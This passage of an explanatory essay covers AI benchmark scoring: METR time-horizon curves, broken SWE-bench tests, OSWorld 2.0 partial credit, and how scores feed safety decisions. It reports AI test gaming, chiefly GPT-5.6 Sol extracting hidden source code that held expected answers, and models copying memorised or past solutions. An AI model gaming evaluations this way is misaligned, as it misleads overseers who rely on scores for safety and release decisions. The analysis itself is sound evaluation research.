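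"Mirage" is also a misleading word for some of the cases Schaeffer and colleagues explain. If a user needs the whole sum to be right, accuracy is the goal, and the model does become useful quite suddenly. A graded metric is still valuable because it gives earlier warning, but the warning is imprecise because small errors in the estimated accuracy per step compound. For a ten-step sum, a forecast that the next model will get 90 percent of steps right, give or take 2 points, implies a pass rate between 28 and 43 percent.

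### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR uses passes and failures to estimate a continuous quantity called the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given probability. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and the model is usually much faster.

The current suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from a second to more than 20 hours. Some of them have graded scores, which METR first turns into passes and failures. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the pass mark for a set of eight-hour AI research tasks is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. METR then fits a curve to each model's results, which METR (2026) sets out in a March note on its modelling assumptions. In a slightly rearranged form, the probability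 of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50 percent horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate $p$ is

$$T_p=h\left(\frac1p-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. The 50 percent horizon was the highest METR had recorded, but the 80 percent horizon was about the same as for older models, so whether the model looked like a large advance depended on the success rate required.

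These two figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.58, a very gradual decline. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers the possibility that every minute of work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. In that case, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent one, or 93 minutes. The curve can be flatter than that because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

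A person deciding what to delegate may need a much higher success rate than 80 percent. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) points out that some work isn't worth automating below 98 percent, particularly where errors are serious and hard to spot. Extending Opus 4.5's curve to 98 percent would give a horizon of about 22 seconds, but the data can't support that figure. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would require roughly 300 varied tasks for each range of lengths, and almost no marking errors. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, no model could pass more than 98 percent of them, and every model's 99 percent horizon would be measured as zero.

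Even the 50 percent figures are rough. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite and repaired or removed tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy loopholes, the estimate became 5 hours 20 minutes. In March METR also corrected a mistake that had made all the fitted curves slightly too flat. The correction lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent.

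Better results can lower a model's 50 percent horizon because of how the curve is fitted. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from about 12 hours to 9. The original failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which raised the predicted success rate on very long tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, so the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent.

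The slope of the curve also changes how large a given improvement looks, as *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) illustrates in a study of how workers rated AI output on job tasks. Suppose a model's success rate at its old horizon rises from 50 to 55 percent and the slope stays the same. The horizon grows by 18 percent on a steeper curve ($\beta = 1.2$) and by 40 percent on a flatter one ($\beta = 0.6$).

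METR puts more weight on the long-run trend than on any one model's figure. That is reasonable because horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude since 2019, so a twofold error hardly affects the slope. METR also reports that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at very similar rates.

### Three ways to count cheating

The time horizon depends on what counts as a pass, and METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is an extreme case. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this OpenAI model than by any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the 50 percent horizon in three ways:

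| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | |

Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which may be untrue. Counting them as successes treats false passes as real ones. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The two larger figures also far exceed the longest task in the suite, which takes less than 30 hours, so they depend almost entirely on the shape of the curve.

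METR called none of the three a robust measurement. It still had to judge whether the model could fully automate AI research. It concluded that the model couldn't, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Using several kinds of evidence was sensible, although benchmark scores can have faulty pass marks too.

### Tests that reject correct work

A false pass makes a model look better than it is, and a test that fails correct work makes it look worse. OpenAI found many such tests in SWE-bench Verified, which developers had used since 2024 to report progress. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of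 59.4 percent of the problems.

In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working solution with a different name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one problem described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

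OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4 percent is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4 percent of all 500. If nobody could pass those except by luck or prior knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 83.6 percent. The best published result at the time was 80.9 percent. Models could exceed 83.6 percent by using memorised answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned an unstated requirement, using memorised information from the software's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem texts.

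OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human supervision flagged 200 of the 731 public problems as broken, while human engineers flagged 249. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that incomplete work could pass. The engineers chose insufficient checking as the main fault for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent in the automated review.

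The best pass rate on these problems had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A score of 80.3 percent means about 587 passes, but by the lower count only 531 problems were sound, so at least 56 of the passes must have come from broken problems. The model may have guessed unstated requirements, submitted incomplete work that still passed the tests, or found the answer somewhere. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

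### Partial credit and finished work

All-or-nothing marking discards a lot of information when tasks are long. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on 108 computer tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by following a guide, finding receipts across several applications and responding to an email that arrives partway through. The first version of the benchmark used only pass or fail. Its developers found this too coarse for long tasks, because an agent that did nothing got the same score as one that missed only a final check. The new version checks the end result against an average of about 27 checkpoints per task.

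If $s_i$ is the share of credit an agent earns on task $i$ out of $N$, the two scores are, as *RSIAgent* (2026) writes them,

$$\text{Partial}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_i s_i,\qquad \text{Binary}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\{s_i=1\}$$

In its best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8 percent and a binary score of 20.6 percent on the same runs, so it earned an average of 43 percent of the credit on the tasks it didn't finish.

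By the ten-step formula, an agent that passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 0.548 would complete about one task in ten million. To complete 20.6 percent of tasks, it would have to pass each checkpoint 94 percent of the time. But checkpoints in the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so neither the checkpoint score nor the completion rate determines the other, and developers need to measure both.

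Whether a partial or binary score is closer to the goal depends on what unfinished work is worth. Suppose one agent earns half the credit on every task, and another finishes 40 percent of tasks and gets nowhere on the rest. The first has the higher partial score (50 against 40), but the second has the higher binary score (40 against 0). The first may save more time if a person can easily finish a half-completed job. But a half-completed expense claim with the wrong amount may be worse than none.

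Partial credit also gives an agent more ways to earn points without doing the job. The benchmark's developers give the example of a request for the shortest walking route. A test that checked only the stops would also reward a driving route. They looked for such loopholes and for checks that would reject acceptable work over harmless formatting differences. They also checked that the checkpoints represented real progress.

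### When the scores guide decisions

OpenAI says evaluation results inform its decisions about safety and release, including those under its Preparedness Framework, which sets rules for handling dangerous capabilities. METR's time horizons have a similar use. For example, METR reported a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as part of an assessment that the model was a low-risk improvement on earlier ones.

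All-or-nothing marking is risky here because it delays the warning. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps, and a company plans to add safeguards once a model succeeds in 20 percent of attempts. A model that gets 70 percent of steps right succeeds in 3 percent of attempts and looks safe. If the next model gets 90 percent of steps right, it succeeds in 35 percent of attempts, crossing the threshold before the company has seen a result near it. Overly strict tests make this worse by understating what the model can do. A false pass is less dangerous here because it leads to unnecessary caution, but it's the more harmful error when testing whether a model is reliable enough to use.

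The same scores influence training when developers use them to choose between methods. A method that improves each step from 50 to 60 percent raises the pass rate from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. A 100-question test would almost certainly not reveal that difference, so the developers might abandon a real improvement. If they choose models by their scores on a benchmark with tests like the one that required `get_annotation`, they favour models that have memorised the projects or guess well at hidden requirements, and the score rises without a matching gain in programming ability. Ordinary accuracy similarly favours models that guess instead of admitting ignorance. The size of this effect in practice is unknown, because the audits examined the tests and not the training decisions that developers based on them.

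Reporting a graded metric alongside the pass rate would address the delayed warning. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends that anyone who wants to claim an ability has emerged first do this, vary the prompts, separate easy from hard problems, and look for internal changes that precede the visible jump. For the cyberattack, the graded metric could be the share of steps completed. It shouldn't replace the pass rate, which is closer to the harm the company wants to prevent.

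Reporting several pass marks helps when people disagree about what score is good enough. OSWorld 2.0 could report the share of tasks on which an agent earned at least 50, 80, 95 and 100 percent of the credit. Average quality equals the area under the curve of pass rate against pass mark (the identity from the box-drawing experiment), so a model with a higher pass rate at every possible mark also has the higher average. If two models' curves cross, their ranking depends on the mark, and readers can use the mark that suits their purpose.

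Error rates for the marker would allow readers to correct the pass rate itself. Suppose the marker fails a share $a$ of good answers and passes a share $b$ of bad ones. If the true pass rate is $q$, the reported one is

$$P=q(1-a)+(1-q)\,b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{P-b}{1-a-b}$$

With $a$ at 15 percent and $b$ at 5 percent, a model that is right 80 percent of the time gets a reported score of 69 percent. Developers can estimate both rates by having experts re-mark a random sample of passes and failures. The rates couldn't be estimated from OpenAI's first audit, because it covered only problems that a model had trouble solving. The rates also differ between models. A model that looks for hidden tests will earn more false passes than one that doesn't, so a correction based on an older model's answers may be badly wrong for a newer one.
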